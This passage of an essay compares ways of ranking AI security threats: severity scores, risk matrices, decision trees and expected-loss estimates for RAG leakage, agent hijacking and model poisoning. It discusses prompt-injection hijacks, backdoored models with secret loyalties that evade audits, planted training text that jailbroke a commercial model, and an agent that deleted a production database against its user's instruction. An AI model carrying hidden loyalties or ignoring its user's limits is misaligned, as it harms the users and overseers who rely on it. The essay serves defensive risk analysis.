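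The ban on averages rules out the most natural way to rank the three threats, which is to score many flaws of each kind and compare the means. *SkillVetBench* (2026) gives mean CVSS scores for flaws in agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that users add to an agent. Memory poisoning averaged 4.54, prompt injection 3.57, supply chain flaws 2.30 and data exposure 1.84. Under the ban, these means can't be used to conclude that hijacking is worse than leakage.

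A small example shows why that doesn't follow. Suppose one category contains two flaws scored 9 and 2, and another contains two flaws scored 6. The means are 5.5 and 6, so the second category looks worse. But if each extra point stands for twice as much damage, the average damage is (2⁹ + 2²)/2 = 258 units in the first category and 2⁶ = 64 in the second. The order of the categories reverses even though the order of the individual flaws stays the same. *SkillVetBench* also argues that CVSS underrates data exposure and supply chain flaws in skills, because much of the danger lies in the instructions the agent follows and the software it fetches while running.

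The AIVSS formula arguably breaks OWASP's own rule. Subtracting a CVSS score from 10 treats the distance between them as a real quantity, and adding up ten traits assumes that half a point for memory counts as much as half a point for autonomy. Reading the result as a severity band hides the false precision of the decimals but doesn't correct any ranking errors caused by those assumptions.

### Cox's case against risk matrices

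Many companies use a risk matrix, which is simpler than a formula. It is a grid with likelihood on one side, severity on the other, and a rating such as low, medium or high in each cell. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) makes four criticisms of this method. A typical matrix gives the same rating to very different risks and can reliably compare only a small fraction of pairs of risks. It can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Its categories are too coarse to guide spending. Its inputs depend on judgement, so two people may give opposite ratings to the same risk.

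Cox's most serious charge is that a matrix can do worse than guessing when severe events are rare and mild ones are common. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain the argument with a grid of four cells. Likelihood and severity are each low or high. Two lows make a low risk, two highs make a high risk, and one of each makes a medium risk. Now suppose that the two are linked by

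likelihood = z − severity

Let severity and likelihood both run from 0 to 1, with "high" starting above 0.5, and let z be 0.75. A hazard with severity 0.6 then has likelihood 0.15, so its true risk is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09, and the matrix rates it medium. A hazard with severity and likelihood both at 0.375 has a true risk of about 0.14, but the matrix rates it low. With these numbers, every hazard in the medium cells is a smaller risk than every hazard in the low cell.

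This pattern could easily arise with AI threats. Poisoned weights in a widely used model would be severe but seem rare, while searches that ignore permissions are probably common but often expose little of importance.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested the argument on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The more severe infections were indeed much rarer, but the matrix still sorted the real infections correctly, with every medium risk larger than every low one. They could reproduce Cox's error only by adding invented hazards that fitted the trend in the data. They confirmed his complaint about coarse ratings, since the largest risk in the low category was about 1,000 times the smallest. They conclude that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them.

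*Yet another article about risk matrices* (Talbot, 2023) defends the method from a practitioner's perspective and also promotes risk assessment software. Talbot replies that hardly anyone uses a four-cell grid, that competent assessors bring in other evidence, and that companies should decide on spending separately, after the rating. He also points out that Cox himself recommended only that people use matrices "with caution". These replies support using the matrix as an aid to discussion, but not to settle a close order, which ranking three threats requires.

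Talbot adds that rare but severe events are difficult for every method, which is true when nobody knows the probabilities. But in Cox's example the probabilities are known, and multiplying the numbers gives the right order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) therefore recommends replacing the categories with ranges and probabilities wherever possible.

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports randomised experiments with 2,699 participants in total, in which a matrix did not always convey risks better than plain text. Labels that reflected the unequal steps of the scale helped.

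Two of Cox's complaints about risk matrices also apply to AIVSS, although it is not a matrix. One is ambiguous inputs, as in the dispute over half a point for self-modification. The other is coarse ratings, which OWASP's ten examples illustrate. Their CVSS ratings range from Low to Critical, so 36 of the 45 possible pairs fall in different bands. After the adjustment for agents, seven examples are Critical and three are High, so only 21 pairs do. *CORTEX* (2025), a scoring system for AI risks drawn from more than 1,200 recorded incidents, starts from likelihood multiplied by impact. The same objections apply to it wherever those inputs are categories instead of measured quantities.

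### Decision trees

Another approach, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), produces a decision instead of a score. An analyst answers a few questions about a flaw, and each combination of answers leads to an action. In the version from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the analyst answers four questions: whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker can automate the attack, whether the attack gives partial or total control, and how much it would harm the organisation's mission and the public. The result is one of four instructions, ranging from fixing the flaw on the normal schedule to acting immediately.

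The question about harm has a small table of its own, which *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* reproduces:

| Role in the organisation's mission | Minimal harm to the public | Material harm | Irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Low | Medium | High |
| Support | Medium | Medium | High |
| Essential | High | High | High |

An office assistant that drafts replies to suppliers probably plays a supporting role, so a salary leak that did material harm would rate Medium. A clinic's assistant that exposed addiction records could rate High, because nobody can make those records secret again. The same fault in the search software would then lead to different actions in the two organisations. CVSS base scores leave out such differences by design, which is the main reason to prefer a decision tree.

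SSVC also has coarse categories, and five of the nine cells in the table are High. But the analyst never adds or multiplies the answers, so a company that disagrees with an outcome can see which answer produced it and dispute that answer. However, SSVC doesn't produce a ranking. If a hijackable agent and a poisoned adapter both need immediate action, the tree provides no basis for choosing which to address first. OWASP is drafting an SSVC method for agents and intends companies to use it with AIVSS.

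### Microsoft's scale for AI flaws

Some vendors publish fixed ratings for types of flaw. Microsoft announced one such scale in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) and uses the current version to sort incoming reports. It rates a prompt injection as Critical if an attacker can use it to steal another user's data or perform privileged actions without the victim clicking anything. If the victim has to click at least once, the rating drops to Important. Adversarial inputs that achieve the same results get the same ratings, even though the technique differs.

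On this scale, the zero-click EchoLeak is Critical and the one-click SearchLeak would be Important, yet Microsoft called SearchLeak critical. Microsoft describes the scale as a guideline and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, so its rating doesn't strictly contradict the scale, but even a simple scale leaves room for judgement.

Microsoft rates the severity of leaks mainly by what gets out. Making a model reveal another user's input is rated Important if the input is confidential and Low if it isn't, while extracting the system prompt doesn't count as a vulnerability. These ratings apply only when the attacker gets the information through the model. If the cause is something else, such as badly configured storage, Microsoft uses its existing rules for software. Its scale for online services also bases severity on how Microsoft classifies the exposed data. Different forms of RAG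 leakage can therefore be rated on different scales.

Microsoft's scale ranks a hijack that steals data without a click above the extraction of confidential input. This is the closest any of these systems comes to ordering two of the three threats. The current version doesn't list model poisoning, and Microsoft reserves the right to rate unlisted flaws as it sees fit.

Newer proposals won't fill that gap because they concern jailbreaks, which are ways to make a model produce material its developer trained it to refuse. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a scale that Anthropic proposed in June 2026 and is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they give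 an attacker, how broadly they work and how easy they are to use.

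## On what grounds could one threat be ranked above another?

Severity scores can't rank the three threats, so any ranking has to be based on how much harm each one does, how often and to whom. Writers on AI security have made a serious case for ranking each of the three first. Much of their disagreement comes from measuring different things.

### The case for agent hijacking

An attacker can hijack an agent without an account or access to the model. RK (2026), in *AI agents are exposing a security gap between the data they read*, points out that the attacker only has to reach something the model will eventually read, such as a support ticket or a product review. The attacker spends almost nothing on each attempt and loses almost nothing if it fails. RK thinks the model "is rarely the weak point" and blames the system around it. Developers often give an agent far wider access than its task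 needs because that is the fastest way to get a demonstration working.

A successful hijack also leads to an action instead of a bad answer. *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, a May 2026 brief by Crovitz, Salvador and Mahmood from the America First Policy Institute, describes how much an agent can destroy even without an attacker. In July 2025, an agent owned by the startup Replit deleted a live production database, although its user had told it not to. A hijacker in control of the same agent could have done at least as much damage and chosen when to do it.

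The main reply is that the agent's owner decides what it can do. If the company's assistant can draft emails but not send them, a hijacker can only make it write a bad draft. RK recommends narrow permissions and human approval for any action with serious consequences, however confident the model sounds. Crovitz and colleagues also recommend sandboxing, or running the agent's programs in isolation from other systems. With these limits, the company can estimate the worst outcome in advance.

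But Crovitz and colleagues note that not every organisation has adopted these limits. The limits also hinder an agent most where it is most useful. An agent that maintains a live system needs permission to change it, so at worst it can destroy nearly all of the system's value.

### The case for model poisoning

In *AI Integrity*, Dave Banerjee and Onni Aarne base their argument mainly on how many people a poisoned model reaches. In their scenario, set in late 2028, a few coding agents write roughly 95% of new code at the top US technology companies. Chinese intelligence poisons one agent so that it adds subtle bugs when it recognises American software. Nobody finds out for nine months, and by then nobody can tell sound code from poisoned code, so government and industry have to rewrite years of work. A hijacker would have to succeed against thousands of separate agents to do similar damage.

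Some officials share this concern. Crovitz and colleagues report that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, named model poisoning and insiders at AI companies as concrete worries. They add that fear of poisoning is slowing the Pentagon's use of agents.

The most extreme version of the argument concerns secret loyalties, which are hidden tendencies to serve one person, company or state. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, considers a scenario in which an attacker plants such a loyalty in an advanced AI system and the system then helps the attacker seize power. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the ICML machine learning conference, reports that people can already train simple secret loyalties into open models, and that these get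 past audits that examine only a model's behaviour. The paper also mentions a deployed frontier model that looked up one individual's views before answering some political questions. This case shows that a hidden bias can reach the public, but it doesn't show that an attacker planted the bias.

On the other hand, a poisoner has to act before the model is trained, and there are few confirmed cases. A few hundred documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor, but they have to get past the developer's filters. The best-known case involves DeepSeek's R1 model. According to *AI Integrity*, a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" placed text in public code repositories, DeepSeek trained on it, and users could then bypass the model's safety rules. This is evidence that one outsider can influence a commercial model, but the effect was a jailbreak that a user had to trigger, which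 is much milder than secret sabotage. Crovitz and colleagues also rely on this case, but they took it from *AI Integrity*, so their account is not independent evidence.

Banerjee suggests that there are few known cases because victims are reluctant to admit that someone compromised their systems and attackers have no reason to publicize their attacks. That is a good reason not to treat the shortage as proof of safety, but there would also be few known cases if the attacks were very rare.

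Attackers also face a tension between harming many users and staying hidden. A backdoor that reacts to all American software would harm many people, but the developer's own tests might trigger it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that attackers could instead use a secret passphrase, which insiders would place in the files of chosen companies. That backdoor would be harder to find, but the attackers would need an insider at each target and would lose much of the advantage of poisoning a shared model.

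### The case for RAG leakage

Leakage can happen without an attacker, for example when an intern's question brings up the payroll file. IBM researchers quoted in Cybersecurity Dive (2026) describe AI incidents caused by basic access-control gaps that "don't even require attacker sophistication". They were writing about IBM's yearly study of companies that have suffered data breaches, so the remark covers more than retrieval systems.

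IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of the companies with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. Of all 602 companies in the study, 40% had access controls on their AI models and data. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts AI-related breaches at 21% of the total. If these figures describe the same controls, they give:

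- with controls: about 10 of 241 companies had an AI-related breach, or 4%
- without controls: about 116 of 361 did, or 32%

The gap is probably exaggerated, because a company that has just had such a breach is more likely to decide that its controls weren't "proper". The gap also doesn't prove that the missing controls caused the breaches, but it supports the view that ordinary access control matters a great deal.

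Legal liability strengthens the case. According to IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, 32% of the breaches studied led to a fine, and almost half of the fines were above $100,000. Exposing clients' personal data can lead to regulatory action even if the cause was a search error.

Business leaders worry about leaks as well. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, 34% of respondents named data leaks as their leading concern about generative AI, and 29% named attackers' growing capabilities. A year earlier the figures were 22% and 47%. The survey had no questions specifically about hijacking or poisoning. Such large changes in one year may also reflect shifts in attention more than changes in the danger.

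A RAG system can leak only what its store holds. IBM put the average cost of a stolen customer record at $160 in 2025, so the theft of 10,000 client records would cost about $1.6 million at that rate. A company can reduce this exposure by removing files the assistant doesn't need. The average can mislead, though, because leaking a clinic's addiction records could do far more harm than leaking a list of addresses.

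Liability is also a minority of the cost of a breach, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Legal fees, fines and notification grew faster than other costs, but investigating the breach and losing business still make up about 63% of the total. Liability is also not unique to leakage, because a hijacked agent that emails client files to a stranger can lead the same regulator to investigate.

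### The same formula in three deployments

One way to compare the arguments is to estimate what each threat would cost a particular organisation in an average year:

yearly loss = attempts × chance of success × number affected × loss for each

For leakage, "attempts" includes innocent questions that could retrieve a file the user isn't allowed to see. All the inputs below are invented. Each incident counts only under its cause, so a hijack that leaks data counts as hijacking.

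| | Help desk that searches client files | Coding agent with production access | Publisher whose model 5,000 firms use |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG leakage | 200 × 0.02 × 50 × $200 = $40,000 | 20 × 0.02 × 50 × $200 = $4,000 | 20 × 0.02 × 50 × $200 = $4,000 |
| Agent hijacking | 50 × 0.02 × 1 × $5,000 = $5,000 | 200 × 0.01 × 1 × $100,000 = $200,000 | 50 × 0.01 × 1 × $100,000 = $50,000 |
| Model poisoning | 0.01 × 0.5 × 10,000 × $50 = $2,500 | 0.01 × 0.5 × 1 × $2,000,000 = $10,000 | 0.1 × 0.2 × 5,000 × $20,000 = $2,000,000 |

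A different threat ranks first each time. At the help desk, leakage ranks first because people ask many questions and each leak exposes 50 client files. The help desk's agent can do little except look things up and answer, so a hijack costs only $5,000. A hijacked coding agent can damage a live system, which raises the cost of each hijack to $100,000.

The publisher is a more attractive target for poisoning, so the calculation uses one attempt every ten years for it and one every hundred years for the other two. The publisher's filters stop four attempts in five, but a successful attempt reaches all 5,000 firms.

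The ranking also depends on whose losses one counts. The publisher's customers bear nearly all of the $2 million expected annual loss. Each customer's expected loss from this route is 0.1 × 0.2 × $20,000 = $400 a year. A regulator could therefore rank poisoning first, while each of the 5,000 firms could reasonably rank it near the bottom.

### An average year or the worst one

The poisoning figures average a few terrible years with many in which nothing happens. Ranking the threats by the cost of a single successful attack changes the order, even though the inputs are the same.

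| | Help desk | Coding agent | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG leakage | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Agent hijacking | $5,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Model poisoning | $500,000 | $2,000,000 | $100,000,000 |

Poisoning now ranks first in all three deployments. Banerjee and Aarne's scenario is an argument of this kind, whereas RK covers attacks that could happen on any working day.

An organisation that could survive any of these losses can plan by the average, but one that a single large loss would bankrupt has good reason to look at the worst case. Typical and extreme losses also differ widely in ordinary cybercrime. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry body, puts the median annual loss from a breach at nearly $3 million, but the average in the costliest tenth of events at more than $28 million. Resilience, a cyber insurer, reports in its *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk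 Report* (2026) that extortion made up 5.8% of its claims but nearly three-quarters of its losses.

Poisoning a shared model also makes many firms lose money at the same time. Suppose each of the 5,000 firms had its own independent 2% chance of losing $20,000 in a year. About 100 firms would be hit, and total losses would nearly always fall between $1.4 million and $2.6 million. If the risk instead came from one shared model being poisoned, there would be a 2% chance that every firm lost $20,000, for a total of $100 million, and a 98% chance that none lost anything. The average loss is $2 million in both cases, but an insurer covering all 5,000 firms would need far larger reserves in the second case.

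Worst-case ranking has its own weakness. Someone can always imagine something worse, so a ranking by imagined harm alone favours whichever threat has the most inventive writers. A planner can set a limit by ignoring any single loss with less than a 1% chance of happening in a year. Poisoning has a 0.5% chance at the help desk and the coding firm, so it is ignored there, and leakage and hijacking lead again. It has a 2% chance at the publisher and stays first. With a limit of 0.5%, poisoning would lead everywhere, so the choice of limit can decide the order.

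### Before or after defences

Ward and Harguess distinguish inherent risk, the risk before any defences, from residual risk, the risk that remains after them. Comparing one threat's inherent risk with another's residual risk can produce almost any ranking. For example, someone who assumes tight permissions when judging hijacking but weak data filters when judging poisoning will tend to rank poisoning higher because of those assumptions.

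The coding agent shows how much defences could matter. Hijacking costs $200,000 a year and poisoning $10,000. If p is the success rate at which the two are equal, then

200 × p × $100,000 = $10,000

so p = 0.0005, or 0.05%. Hijacking therefore falls level with poisoning when its success rate drops from 1% to one attempt in 2,000. OpenAI's internal tests put the failure rate of GPT-6 Astra against indirect injections at 0.21%. At that rate hijacking would still cost $42,000 a year, about four times as much as poisoning.

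The company doesn't have to rely on the model alone. Hijacking leads by a factor of 20, and any combination of changes that reduces its cost 20-fold would erase that lead. For example, a filter could cut the success rate to 0.2% while tighter permissions cut the damage from each hijack to $25,000. The lead would also disappear if someone tried to poison the model once every five years instead of once a century, because poisoning would then cost $200,000 too.

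Based on its claims, Resilience argues that containing an attack matters far more than how often attackers try. That favours ranking threats by residual risk, at least for a company that already has defences running.

How much loss a fix would prevent for its cost is a better guide to what to fix first than residual risk. If a permission check costs the help desk $10,000 a year and prevents 90% of its leakage, saving $36,000, it is an easy choice. A customer can do much less about poison in a model it rents, so poisoning might not belong at the top of its list even if the estimated risk is large.

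Neglect is another possible ground, because extra work may achieve more where others have done little. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scores 16 security frameworks on how well they cover 193 threats to multi-agent systems. On a three-point scale, data leakage averaged 1.34, the second-lowest of nine categories and well below 2, which the researchers treat as the minimum acceptable score. This suggests that published guidance on leakage is thin. The scores don't measure how much damage leakage does, and the researchers used generative AI to draw up the list of threats, which an expert then reviewed.

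### Ranking by cause or by outcome

Hijacking is a cause and leakage is an outcome, so writers classify similar incidents differently. Crovitz and colleagues present EchoLeak as agent hijacking, while Ward and Harguess treat prompt injection as a common way to make a RAG system disclose information, which puts such attacks under leakage.

Suppose an organisation records ten incidents in a year, each costing $100,000:

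| Cause | Data leaked | Other harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hijacking | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Search that ignored permissions | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 10 |

The ten incidents can be sorted by cause, into seven hijacks and three search errors, or by outcome, into seven leaks and three other incidents. Four of the hijacks leaked data, so a list with one line for hijacking and another for leakage would count them twice. It would show 14 incidents and $1.4 million in losses, although the organisation had ten incidents and lost $1 million.

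Published surveys have the same problem. In IBM's 2025 report, companies that had suffered an AI incident could choose more than one type. They named supply chain compromise in 30% of cases, model inversion in 24%, model evasion in 21%, prompt injection in 17% and data poisoning in 15%. The shares add up to 107%, so some incidents must be counted more than once.

Counting each incident once removes the duplication, but the ranking can still depend on which heading a loss is counted under. If half of the coding agent's $200,000 hijacking loss came from documents that the agent took from a retrieval store, sorting by outcome would move that $100,000 to leakage. Leakage would then total $104,000 and rank above hijacking at $100,000, even though the attacks and the total loss were the same.

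Causes are more useful for choosing defences, while outcomes are more useful to a lawyer deciding which clients to notify. Outcomes also suit many insurers. Chubb, for example, says AI multiplies existing perils such as cybercrime and liability instead of creating new categories of claims. A company can record both the cause and the outcome of each incident, provided it uses only one of them to calculate totals.

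### Which inputs have real data behind them?

The number affected is the easiest input to replace with a real figure. A company can count the files in its store, and a publisher knows roughly how many firms use its model. Both are less certain how many of those files or firms one attack would reach.

Hijacking has the best evidence on success rates. The invented rates of 1% and 2% are within the range testers have measured on recent models, although a real attacker may do better or worse. For leakage, laboratory rates run from zero to nearly 100% depending on how the system checks permissions, so a company would have to test its own system. The evidence on poisoning comes mostly from small models that researchers poisoned themselves.

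The rate of attempted attacks is the least reliable input to a ranking. A company could count the hostile emails its filters catch, but not those they miss. Nobody has published a usable rate for poisoning, so an estimate of one attempt in a hundred years is a guess, and one in ten years would be equally easy to defend.

Threats could be ranked by the average loss per incident, but the published figures don't match these threats well. In IBM's 2026 study, incidents involving model inversion cost $6.07 million on average, and those involving prompt injection cost $5.89 million. Baker Donelson adds that data poisoning was also among the costliest types. These figures don't show that leakage costs more than hijacking, because IBM defines model inversion as reconstructing a model's training data, which isn't RAG leakage, and prompt injection includes attacks on systems that aren't agents.

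The difference is also too small to support a ranking. About 126 companies in the 2026 study had an AI-related breach. If prompt injection made up 17% of those, as it did a year earlier, the $5.89 million is an average over about 21 companies. If one of them had lost $3.8 million more, the two averages would have been equal. IBM's 2025 report says its sample isn't statistical, so nobody can calculate a margin of error for its results.

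The averages also leave out very small and very large breaches. The breaches in the 2025 report ranged from 2,960 to 113,620 records, which excludes the catastrophes on which the case for poisoning depends and the help desk's invented leak of 50 files. The invented cost of $200 per file is close to IBM's $160 per customer record, but a tiny leak could cost much more per file, because an investigation costs money however few files are involved.

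Using an average where it doesn't apply can reverse a ranking. The $5.89 million average comes from large breaches, but the help desk's agent can do little harm, and each hijack there costs $5,000. Using the average instead would raise the cost of hijacking to $5.89 million a year, well above that of leakage.

Resilience's insurance claims for the first half of 2026 included no losses from prompt injection, model exploitation or misuse of agents, while 85.3% of its losses came from social engineering, in which an attacker deceives a person. IBM's study, by contrast, found that more than a fifth of breached companies had a breach of an AI model or application.

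The two findings can both be true. IBM (2026) says the most common causes of its AI breaches were compromised APIs (the connections between programs), applications or plug-ins, and badly configured cloud systems, at 27% each. An insurer might reasonably classify those attacks as not specific to AI. Some hijacks may also be hidden among claims for employees' mistakes. Resilience's sample of losses is also small. It received 45.9 claims per 100 policies, and 3.4% of those claims led to a loss, or about 1.6 losses per 100 policies. Half a year of such claims could easily include no examples of a rare kind of attack.

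The absence of claims is still evidence against very high hijacking losses at insured companies in early 2026. If typical firms with agents were losing $200,000 a year to hijacking, Resilience would probably have received some claims, unless few of its clients had agents or the losses fell within their deductibles.

### A test by ranges

Since most of the inputs are uncertain, a stricter test compares ranges instead of single figures. One threat outranks another only if its lowest plausible loss is greater than the other's highest. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, defines this rule for choosing between decisions with uncertain gains and calls it interval dominance.

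Suppose the number affected and the loss for each are known, but the number of attempts and the success rate could each be half or double the figure used above. The yearly loss could then range from a quarter of the original estimate to four times that estimate. The table compares the two largest losses in each deployment.

| Deployment | Larger loss | Next largest | Does the order hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
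| Help desk | Leakage: $10,000 to $160,000 | Hijacking: $1,250 to $20,000 | No |
| Coding agent | Hijacking: $50,000 to $800,000 | Poisoning: $2,500 to $40,000 | Yes |
| Publisher | Poisoning: $500,000 to $8,000,000 | Hijacking: $12,500 to $200,000 | Yes |

At the help desk, the ranges overlap, so an eightfold difference between the original estimates isn't enough to put leakage first. The other two rankings pass the test, but only under the table's assumption that the company knows the number of poisoning attempts to within a factor of two.

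A factor of ten is more realistic for an input that nobody has measured. For the coding agent, poisoning could then cost up to $200,000, well above hijacking's minimum of $50,000. For the publisher, poisoning could cost as little as $100,000, which is below hijacking's maximum of $200,000. With that change, no threat clearly ranks first in any of the three deployments.

The test can be too strict when two threats depend on the same unknown. Suppose leaks expose 200 client files a year, hijacks expose 100 files of the same kind, and each exposed file costs between $50 and $800. Leakage then costs between $10,000 and $160,000 a year, and hijacking between $5,000 and $80,000. These ranges overlap, but leakage costs twice as much as hijacking whatever the cost per file. Troffaes describes a rule called maximality that handles such cases by looking at the difference between two options under each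 possible assumption. A company should therefore compare threats under the same assumptions where it can, and use separate ranges only for unrelated inputs.

Troffaes also shows how far the choice of rule can change the answer. In one example, a coin has a chance of heads somewhere between 28% and 70%, and a gambler can choose among six bets. A gambler who wants the highest worst-case average payoff takes a bet that pays 2.35 either way. One who wants the highest best-case average takes a bet that pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads. Interval dominance rules out only one of the six bets, but the list of remaining bets never grows as the range for the coin narrows. The worst-case rule usually picks a single bet even when the gambler knows nothing about the coin. Similarly, a ranking of threats can look definite even when it is based on almost no information.
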